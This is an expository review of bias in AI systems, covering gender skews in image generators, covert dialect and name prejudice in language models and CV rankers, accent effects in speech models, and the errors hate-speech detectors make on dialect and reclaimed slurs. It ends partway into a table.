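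On this evidence, most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was copying from the training data. The model had learned what pictures look like when the caption just says "engineer". Someone who types that word still gets one woman in ten pictures, and those pictures may end up in later training sets. The finding matters more for the choice of remedy, because Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which would be easy to overlook if the model alone seemed to be at fault.

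### The guidance setting

Some of the remaining exaggeration may come from a setting called the guidance scale, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, the generator aims at the distribution

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)^w,

where x is a picture, y the prompt and w the guidance scale. The term p(x) is the probability of the picture without any prompt, and p(y | x) expresses how well the prompt fits it. At w = 1, the generator follows what it learned.

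Suppose men and women are equally common in pictures overall, and "engineer" fits every picture of a man three times as well as every picture of a woman. At w = 1, 75% of the generated engineers would be men. At w = 2, the ratio would be 3² to 1, so 90% would be men. At w = 7.5, the setting Gupta and Brown used, almost none would be women. Real generators are less extreme, since some pictures of women fit the prompt as well as any picture of a man. But raising w still increases the share of men, without any change to the data or the trained model.

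Kim and colleagues found that bias in FLUX.2, a recent image generator, increased with the guidance scale. Models that other researchers had corrected to produce balanced groups became less balanced when the scale changed. Roos and colleagues likewise raised and lowered bias by changing only how they sampled images, without altering the models themselves. Audits of the same generator can therefore produce different results if they use different settings.

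### Recent generators

The gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures has not improved steadily. The share of men in Gupta and Brown's pictures was 77.0% in the first generation they tested, then 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. In *BAFIS* (2026), more than 55% of the faces from Midjourney 6.1, Playground 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were male with both English and German prompts. When German prompts named the occupation directly, over 80% of the faces from Playground 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were male, perhaps because the basic form of most German job titles is masculine.

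Some recent image generators mostly show women in jobs associated with women. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested 12 occupations and found mostly male chief executives, developers and police officers, and mostly female nurses, hairdressers and librarians. Only teachers were split almost evenly. The results are rough because each model produced only ten pictures per occupation, but they look more like conventional stereotypes than Gupta and Brown's do.

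Commercial image generators can skew in opposite directions on gender even when the prompt names no occupation. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, requested 3,200 pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. The OpenAI model's results varied greatly with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". Software classified about 96% of the people from each generator as white. Neither company publishes its training pictures, so nobody outside can tell how much of this is amplification. But both companies presumably used web pictures, so their opposite gender results suggest that selection or later tuning plays a large part.

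Language models that invent people come closest to the 100/0 pattern. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89%. The models ran at their default settings, which normally involve some random sampling, so the probabilities they gave each gender must have been very lopsided. Web text about an occupation is unlikely to be this uniform, so the models probably exaggerated its gender imbalance, although post-training may be responsible.

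The uniformity sometimes went against the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most profiles had the gender that is in the minority in the real job, and in 20 of those 27 the majority were women. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of chefs in the United States. Gemini's profiles were about as racially varied as the real workforce within most occupations, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

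## Stereotypes about dialects, accents and names in language models

Language models can stereotype real people as well as imaginary ones like the workers in van der Linden and colleagues' profiles. A letting agent might use a model to sort messages from would-be tenants, or a recruiter might use one to rank CVs. Even if the text mentions neither race nor class, a dialect or first name can suggest both.

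### How an association becomes a judgement

During pretraining, a language model learns which words often occur together, including the words people use to describe one another. Carolin Holtermann of the University of Hamburg points out in an article by the German broadcaster DW that a model can pick up prejudice from what others write about dialect speakers. Dialect speakers' own writing might counteract this, but filters remove much of it from the training data.

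Suppose a user asks a model to complete the sentence "The person who wrote 'he running late' is". The model might give "lazy" a probability of 0.06%, compared with 0.03% when the message is "he is running late". A chatbot that samples from these probabilities would write "lazy" about six times in 10,000 answers instead of three, so someone who read a few hundred answers would probably not notice the difference.

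A small shift matters more when the model has to choose between two answers. Let s be the logarithm of the odds of "accept" over "reject", so that

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A bias against a dialect is most likely to change the decision for borderline applicants. If s is the log-odds of acceptance, an applicant with s = 0.1 has a 52.5% chance of being accepted. If the applicant's dialect lowers s by 0.2, the probability falls to 47.5%, and a system that always gives the more likely answer rejects them instead of accepting them. For an applicant with s = 2, the same shift lowers the probability from 88% to 86%, so the system still accepts them.

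### Same meaning, different dialect

Comparing ordinary posts in two dialects would not isolate the effect of dialect, because the posts also differ in subject. Sociolinguists of the 1960s dealt with this problem through the matched-guise technique, in which people rate recordings of one speaker saying the same phrase in different accents. People do judge speakers by dialect. The linguist Sharese King found that speakers seemed more criminal to others when they gave an alibi in African American English, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. (African American English is another name for African American Language.)

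King and three colleagues then adapted the technique to language models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, put sentences in African American English and Standard American English into prompts about the person speaking. The prompts did not mention race. For n pairs of sentences with the same meaning, the association between the dialect and an adjective a is

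q(a) = (1/n) × Σ_i log [P(a | dialect sentence i) / P(a | standard sentence i)].

A positive value means that the model links the adjective more strongly with speakers of African American English. In the example above, the probability of "lazy" doubled, so that pair would contribute log 2, or 0.69. Averaging over many pairs limits the effect of any one unusual sentence.

GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced stereotypes about speakers of African American English that were more negative than any that experiments had recorded among people about African Americans. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the human surveys asked openly about African Americans and some respondents no doubt hid their views. The models were also more likely to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

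Hofmann and colleagues asked models to judge criminal defendants using only something each defendant had said, in either African American English or Standard American English. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death for a murderer, they chose death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. A real case file contains far more information, so these gaps are a poor guide to the size of the effect in court. But they show that dialect alone can change a decision when the model has little other information.

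Two findings suggest that misunderstanding the dialect is not the main cause of the models' bias. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that language models recognise that matched standard and dialect texts mean the same thing, but still perform worse on the dialect texts. This gap builds up over several stages, from splitting text into tokens through pretraining and post-training to use.

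### Race or prestige?

African American English is associated with Black speakers and has low prestige in schools and offices, so comparing it with Standard American English cannot show whether a model is reacting to the association with Black speakers or to the low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, added two Nigerian varieties to separate these factors. Nigerian Standard English is the language of government and national news, while Nigerian Pidgin is a mixed language with much less official standing.

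Suppose that a model's rating of a speaker drops by r if the variety is associated with Black speakers and by p if the variety has low prestige. The differences between ratings would then be

- Standard American English minus African American English: r + p
- Standard American English minus Nigerian Standard English: r
- Nigerian Standard English minus Nigerian Pidgin: p

The first difference mixes the two penalties, and the others separate them. The separation is imperfect because Nigerian Standard English may also suggest that the speaker is foreign, and Pidgin is less familiar to the models. In *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani and Shode (2024) estimate that about 120 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, but people rarely wrote it until recently. They found that generative models work with the related West African Pidgin used by the BBC, which differs from Nigerian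 Pidgin in vocabulary and word order.

Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 260 groups of sentences. Each group expressed the same meaning in four language varieties. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and Abdullah and Orji measured how much weight they gave to favourable adjectives such as "reliable", "trustworthy" and "capable" and unfavourable ones such as "shady", "corrupt" and "unstable".

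The researchers chose housing partly because human prejudice there is well documented. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) reports Abdullah's account of American experiments in which landlords received phone calls in different dialects. Callers who sounded Black received fewer offers of viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income. The three settings also differ in closeness, since a landlord may never meet a tenant but a roommate shares a kitchen, so the researchers could check whether bias changes as the relationship becomes more personal.

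The study found that the models associated the dialects with different stereotypes. It produced over half a million scores across 31,200 combinations of ten models, four varieties, three settings and 260 groups, an average of at least 16 scores per combination. The scores are not independent of one another, and the evidence about how models treat other sentences comes from 260 meanings.

Orji argues that any difference in a model's response must come from the dialect, because the four versions have the same meaning. However, they can also differ in formality. People who can write both Pidgin and Standard English usually choose between them to suit the occasion, and a landlord might find a casual message inappropriate whatever the writer's background. Adding an informal message in Standard American English would help separate the effects of dialect and formality.

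Language models may be prejudiced against a variety of English even when it is prestigious in its own country. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in Nigerian English and in a standard version. The model rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and described local features as "informalities" or "errors", although national broadcasters use this variety. When asked to rewrite the texts, it moved them towards non-Nigerian norms. Four texts is a very small sample, but the result would make sense if models learn which varieties are prestigious from mostly American and British writing.

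German dialects provide a test in which race plays little part. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, which signals region and sometimes class. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including GPT-5 and Llama, rated dialect speakers less favourably than speakers of Standard German. The models more often linked dialect with being uneducated and Standard German with being educated or trustworthy. Low prestige is evidently enough to produce prejudice. Race may add to that prejudice in the American case, but the German results cannot show by how much.

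### Overt and covert prejudice

A model's prejudice against a group is overt when the prompt names the group, and covert when the prompt contains only an indirect sign of it, such as dialect. Live Science's *Common AI models believe racist stereotypes about African Americans* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave flattering descriptions such as "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans, but attached negative stereotypes to people who wrote in African American English.

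Hofmann and colleagues concluded that post-training based on human preferences had widened this difference by making the overt stereotypes more favourable while leaving the covert ones much as they were. Part of the evidence is a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of post-training.

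The way post-training works makes their conclusion plausible. In a common version, developers adjust the model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where x is a prompt, y the model's answer and r a score that predicts how much human raters would like the answer. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, π₀, and β sets the price of moving them. If the prompts include questions about African Americans, a racist answer receives a low score and training makes it less likely. If no prompt asks for a judgement of someone who writes in dialect, nothing in the first term rewards a change there, and the second term discourages one. The model may still generalise from one kind of prompt to the other, since both use the same parameters, but the training does not ensure it.

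Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, compares the companies' efforts to a game of whack-a-mole in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, saying they have improved only on the faults that critics attacked. The German study supports her view, because naming someone as a dialect speaker increased the models' bias more than using dialect in the text did, which is the reverse of the American pattern. Developers have had strong reasons to stop chatbots from insulting African Americans, but presumably much weaker ones to stop them from calling Bavarians uneducated.

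When 19 more recent language models rated the same sentence in both American dialects, all of them judged the African American version angrier and less professional, and 18 judged it more toxic. Hate-speech detection has the same problem. But when the models rated applicants' employability from their names, they systematically favoured names typical of minorities. Fine-tuning seems to have overcorrected for names without correcting the bias against the dialect. A developer who tested only names might conclude that the models were biased in favour of Black people.

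Testers can find covert bias in a finished product if they submit enough matched pairs and the product makes a choice that the bias can change, such as the jobs and verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments. Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests of a model's output will not catch covert bias, because it lies in the probabilities and not in the text. That is true of tests that use only a few free-form answers, as the "lazy" example shows, but it is too strong as a general rule.

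### Spoken accents

Some newer models take speech directly, without a separate program to transcribe it. They therefore receive the speaker's accent along with the words, and it can affect their answers even if they recognize every word. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) found that two of their three models transcribed different accents about equally well, yet the answers differed slightly in helpfulness.

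*VIBE*, an evaluation from the same year, shows how much the result depends on the task. It compares the answers that a model gives to speakers with different accents. If P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers of type k that two groups receive, the total variation distance between the groups is

½ × Σ_k |P(k) − Q(k)|.

Suppose a model recommends law to 30% of one group and 20% of another, nursing to 20% of the first group and 30% of the second, and every other occupation equally often to both. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means that a tenth of one group would need different recommendations for the groups to match.

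On a normalised version of this measure, *VIBE* (2026) found an average of 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. These figures come from recordings of 24 people, but the pattern matches that of a larger test with other recordings and accents. The models also ranked similarly by bias in the two tests (a rank correlation of 0.76). An employer who checked only candidate reviews could easily conclude that a model ignores accents, even though it gives noticeably different advice to people who speak differently.

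Questions with fixed answers leave even less room for bias. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to the speaker's demographic characteristics. The language of the question and the order of the options had much larger effects. These results are compatible with *VIBE*, because a weak association can more easily decide between many acceptable pieces of advice than override a factual answer the model has learned.

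### Names on CVs

Names allow a simpler test, since an auditor can change the name on a CV and leave everything else the same. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in 2024 with three open language models, covering more than three million combinations of job, race and gender. They compared which names the models ranked higher for each job. The table gives the results reported in the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024).

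| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Male and female names | 52% | 11% | 37% |

The models never favoured Black men's names over white men's. They also favoured Black women's names over Black men's far more often than the reverse, so Black men did worse than an audit that tested race and gender only separately would have shown.

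GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* reported that the models favoured CVs with white names 85% of the time. This figure is the share of statistical comparisons in which white names had a significant advantage. It does not measure the size of that advantage or how often a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant.

Suppose a model ranks 5,000 CVs with white names and 5,000 with Black names, and an employer interviews the top tenth. If 11% of the white names and 9% of the Black names make the cut, the ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. But with so many CVs, the z-score is

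(0.11 − 0.09) / √[0.1 × 0.9 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)] = 3.3,

so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. If the model did the same for every job, white names would have an advantage in 100% of the comparisons. The study is strong evidence that these models favoured white names consistently, and weaker evidence about how many people would lose an interview.

Names can also affect what a model writes. DW reports that when an applicant in India asked a model to correct an application, one of its changes was to replace the applicant's surname with one that signalled a higher caste. A single case does not show how often this happens, but an audit that only examines scores and rankings would miss it.

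### Why audits disagree

Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for white names, while the 19 models mentioned above favoured names typical of minorities. Both results can be right. The kind of model is one likely reason. Wilson and Caliskan used models that turn a CV and a job description into lists of numbers, u and v, and measure how closely they match:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A similarity model represents each CV as a set of numbers. Changing the name alters these numbers slightly, which can move the CV up or down the ranking. The model writes no answers for human raters to approve or reject. A chatbot that rates applicants has usually been through post-training that penalises racist remarks, and this can bias its ratings in favour of minority applicants. An employer may well use both, with a similarity model to search a large pool of CVs and a chatbot to assess the shortlist.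 The chatbot's bias then cannot help applicants whom the similarity model left off the shortlist.

The form of the question also affects what an audit finds. If a chatbot marks CVs out of ten, two that differ only in the name will often both receive an eight, and the auditor finds no gap. If the chatbot must instead choose between them, even a very slight preference will show, and it can produce the same winner every time. Both methods are valid, but marking resembles a first sift of applicants, while a forced choice resembles a hiring round with one place left.

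The order of the options can also affect the result of a forced choice. A model that picks the first CV 60% of the time, whatever the names, will seem to favour white applicants by 60 to 40 if the auditor always lists them first. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* reports an effect of option order, which suggests that this is a real danger. Auditors can avoid it by presenting every pair in both orders.

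Pooling results across many jobs can also hide gaps, as it did with the pymetrics results, so an audit of one occupation and an audit of fifty can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Most audits are also simpler than real use. A real applicant's background may show in their university, clubs, address and the phrasing of their cover letter, so changing only the name probably misses part of the effect. But real applicants also differ in their qualifications, and a slight preference is less likely to decide the outcome when those differences are clear. These simplifications skew results in opposite directions, so a laboratory result could be too high or too low.

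Tests of finished products avoid some of these problems. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave worse answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English. Typing errors widened the gap. Poor shopping advice is a minor harm compared with losing a job, but the result shows that products available to the public can still have dialect gaps.

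In hiring, a person often makes the final decision, but that person may reproduce the model's bias instead of correcting it. In an experiment described by the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI systems with different levels of racial bias. Participants showed little bias when they chose without recommendations, but reproduced the bias of the system they were using when they received them.

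## Hate-speech detectors that silence some groups and fail to protect others

Dialect can also affect whether a post stays online. Social media companies receive far more posts than people could read, so they use models called detectors to score how hateful or toxic each post seems. A company may remove high-scoring posts automatically or send them to human moderators. A detector's mistakes can silence people who did nothing wrong (false positives) or leave attacks online (false negatives).

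Developers build a typical detector in four steps. They search for posts likely to contain abuse, have people label them, train a model on the labels and choose the score above which it flags a post. Harmless language can become associated with abuse at every step.

### Searching by keyword

Hate speech makes up well under 1% of posts on a platform like Twitter, so annotators who read 1,000 random posts might find only seven hateful ones. Researchers therefore usually search for posts that contain particular words. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) examined five collections of labelled tweets, all gathered at least partly in this way. Two came from a search for 17 terms, one from a search for ten, and two from searches based on Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate terms.

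A keyword search changes how strongly a word is associated with hate. Suppose that 1,000 posts on a platform contain the word "gay" and 50 of them are hateful. A search for slurs finds 40 of the hateful posts and 19 of the 950 harmless ones. In the resulting dataset, 40 of the 59 posts with "gay" are hateful, or 68%, although the true share is 5%. In general,

odds of hate in the dataset = odds of hate on the platform × (s₁ / s₀),

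where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the hateful and harmless posts that the search finds. Here s₁ is 80% and s₀ is 2%, so the search multiplies the odds by 40.

A detector trained on such data learns to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In 2022, the EU's fundamental rights agency found the same problem in its test models, which rated sentences such as "I am Muslim" and "I am Jewish" as offensive.

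Keyword searches can also collect too much of one dialect. According to Davidson and colleagues, one of the Hatebase collections over-represents African American English because Twitter users used the dictionary's terms from that dialect more often than its other terms. For example, the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of tweets by people whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods and 0.15% of tweets by those whose language resembled that of white neighbourhoods.

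A search can also miss most of the abuse that a group receives. In the collection based on 17 terms, most of the tweets labelled sexist were about an Australian television show, and most of those labelled racist were attacks on Muslims. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single author wrote most of the tweets labelled racist. A detector trained on this collection is unlikely to learn to recognise anti-Black racism.

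### What annotators know and believe

Annotators usually see the text of a post but not who wrote it or to whom. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether more information would change annotators' labels. Online workers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and the researchers prompted a third group to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive.

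| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The experiment shows that many labels depend on information that neither the annotators nor the detector normally receive. It does not show which ratings were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

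Annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings, more for some posts than for others. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their views. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The higher people scored on it, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57) and the more racist they found harmless posts in African American English (0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the posts in African American English. An annotator's prejudice is therefore much more likely to leave Black people unprotected from racist posts than to get a post in dialect removed.

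Black and white annotators found the dialect posts about equally offensive, so recruiting more Black annotators may not be enough to correct those labels. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five collections that Davidson and colleagues examined, but the detector trained on it still classified tweets in African American English as sexist nearly twice as often as other tweets.

### From biased labels to false positives

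In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues trained detectors on two of the same collections. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first detector flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second detector wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

Overall accuracy hid the problem, because the first detector was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Judging by these figures, annotators had labelled nearly nine in ten of the dialect tweets offensive, so a detector could score well by flagging almost all of them. The false positive rates are also measured against the annotators' labels, so if annotators wrongly marked harmless dialect tweets as offensive, the true rate of wrongful flags is higher still.

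Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based detector on each of the five collections. They applied the detectors to new tweets, which they sorted by dialect using the statistical model of tweets and census data described earlier.

| How researchers found the training tweets | Who labelled them | Label predicted | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 terms | Researchers | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
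| 17 terms | Activists | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Hatebase | Paid online workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Ten terms | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Random sample plus Hatebase | Paid online workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Nobody had labelled the new tweets, so the gaps could partly reflect real differences in how often people swear. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear. The hate-speech gap reversed for the detector trained on the Hatebase collection, which classified 57.8% of the tweets in African American English as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. A few frequent words therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between the dialects.

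### Choosing a threshold

A trained detector gives each post a score, and the company flags posts that reach a threshold. As with face matching, a higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives. Suppose scores for each kind of post follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Hateful posts average 2 in both the standard variety and a dialect. Harmless posts average 0 in the standard variety but 1 in the dialect, because the detector has learned to associate the dialect with abuse.

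| Threshold | Harmless standard posts flagged | Harmless dialect posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

At a threshold of 1, the detector flags half of the harmless posts in the dialect. The company can cut this to 16% by raising the threshold to 2, but the detector will then miss half of all hateful posts. If the company could reliably recognise posts in the dialect, it could apply the higher threshold only to them, but the detector would still miss half of the hateful posts in that dialect. To reduce both errors, the detector has to get better at distinguishing hateful posts from harmless ones.

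### Commercial services

The detectors of 2019 were small research models. To test whether commercial products had the same faults, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to OpenAI's moderation tool, Perspective API, and products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All five services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also over-flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which people answer hate and often quote it.

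The services also missed much implicit hate, which contains no slurs or threats. One test example claims that the amount of melanin in people's skin determines their worth. The services were especially bad at recognising implicit attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, whose harmless posts they also flagged too often. OpenAI's and Amazon's products did slightly better than the others. Outsiders cannot see the services' training data, so the audit cannot show whether keyword searches or biased labels caused the errors. However, data collected or labelled in those ways would produce this pattern.

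Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give clearer advice on thresholds, since customers often have to choose their own. Better advice would help customers decide which error to accept, but it would not fix the problem when a service scores "I am a gay man" higher than a politely worded attack on gay men. Any threshold that catches the attack would also flag the harmless statement.

### Reclaimed slurs

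Reclaimed slurs are especially difficult for detectors because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of affection from a friend, and detectors have handled them badly for years. HateCheck, a public test suite from 2021, consists of short hateful and harmless sentences that often share a slur or swear word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) notes that the first four models tested on it, two of them commercial, correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained many examples of it.

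Whether a post should be reported often depends on who wrote it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from the affected communities judge 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or "bitch". For each post, the annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the writer belonged to the affected community, and if the writer did not. The researchers then measured the average distance between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

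| Slur | Author assumed to belong to the group | Author assumed to be an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Anti-gay slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A lower number means closer agreement. Perspective API's scores for posts with the n-word were close to those the annotators would give if the author were not Black. Its scores for posts with the anti-gay slur show no such pattern. Some of the errors on those posts did not involve reclaimed uses of the slur, such as when a post used the word as British slang for cigarettes.

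The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement across all the questions was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch". Two annotators gave the same tweet opposite labels because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other found it meaningless. A reclaimed slur may therefore have no single "correct" label, even when all the annotators belong to the community.

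This matters for an audit published in November, in which Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran nine systems on the same 300 posts. The systems were Perspective API (which Google is retiring), four models built for moderation and four general-purpose models, including the now dated GPT-4o. Chance and Chang compared each system's answers with the majority view of the annotators using Cohen's kappa,

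κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e the share expected by chance. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was below zero for nearly every system on the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than almost all of the systems.

The audit is strong evidence that the systems' judgments differ from these annotators' judgments, but weaker evidence of how bad the systems are. When six or nine people barely agree, their majority view is partly chance, and even an ideal detector could not predict it well. The annotators agreed least about which uses of the n-word were reclaimed, which may partly explain the systems' poor results on it. They also assumed that the author belonged to the group, while several of the systems judged only the post. One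 of these systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

Chance and Chang also tried to correct ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, by adding a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and by 6 for derogatory ones. It recognised more reclaimed uses but became more likely to miss real abuse, as it would with a higher threshold. Since the scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as much, the instruction may also have helped the model slightly in distinguishing the two.

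### A random day on Twitter

Tests on selected posts show which kinds of language confuse a detector, but not how well it would work on a platform. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

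The researchers measured the detectors by average precision. They ranked tweets by score, highest first, and at each hateful tweet calculated what share of the tweets up to and including that one were hateful. Average precision is the mean of these shares. It is 100% if all the hateful tweets come first, and about 0.7% if the order is random and 0.7% of tweets are hateful. Across all the models, languages and countries, the average was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets.

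Part of this drop occurs because hateful posts are much rarer on a real platform than in a test dataset. If a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 87% of its flags are correct in a dataset where 30% of posts are hateful. Among a million posts of which 0.7% are hateful, the same detector correctly flags 5,600 and wrongly flags 49,650, so only 10% of its flags are correct.

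The detectors also gave high scores to offensive tweets that attacked no group, which made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Other false positives quoted hateful remarks to question them. The hateful tweets that the detectors missed were disproportionately about politics and gender.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the best model for each language scored an average of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But the amount of labelled data does not explain the results well. English has the most, yet its best score was 10.1%, close to Arabic's 10.2%. The best scores for the four countries were 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya.

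A better explanation may be that academic datasets cover the wrong targets. Attacks on political groups were common in the American and English-language tweets but rare in the datasets. Religious hatred made up 41% of hate in the Indian sample, and the datasets cover it much better. Across the 12 samples, detectors did better where the datasets' targets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. This suggests that adding examples of the attacks people actually receive would help more than adding examples of the kind the datasets already contain.

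With only twelve samples, other differences between them could produce the same correlation. Hate was also most common in India, at 1.7% of tweets, which by itself raises average precision. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so its score is very uncertain. The scores also depend on how hate speech is defined. Tonneau and colleagues counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many laws and platform rules do not protect political groups, so a detector trained under a narrower definition would be counted as missing such posts.

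Even weak detectors can help human moderators decide what to read. If moderators read the 10% of tweets that a detector scores highest, they would find between 70% and 90% of the hateful tweets in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, that would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day. If they read only the top 1%, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, were small, with 8 billion parameters each. Larger recent models may do much better, and platforms have private detectors that can also use a person's earlier posts or the rest of a conversation. The 9.4% is therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. The warning about academic datasets still applies, because a test set full of hate speech will overstate the performance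 of new models as it did that of the old ones.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, which makes software for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises the company. They did not test a Tuteliq product, but they have an interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. For each of eleven languages, they selected about 140 sentences of implicit hate and 882 to 973 harmless ones that resemble hate, such as counter-speech. They ran five systems that anyone can download: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the moderation model Qwen3Guard, and another moderation model, PolyGuard. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmless sentences flagged,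 then the share of implicit hate missed.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
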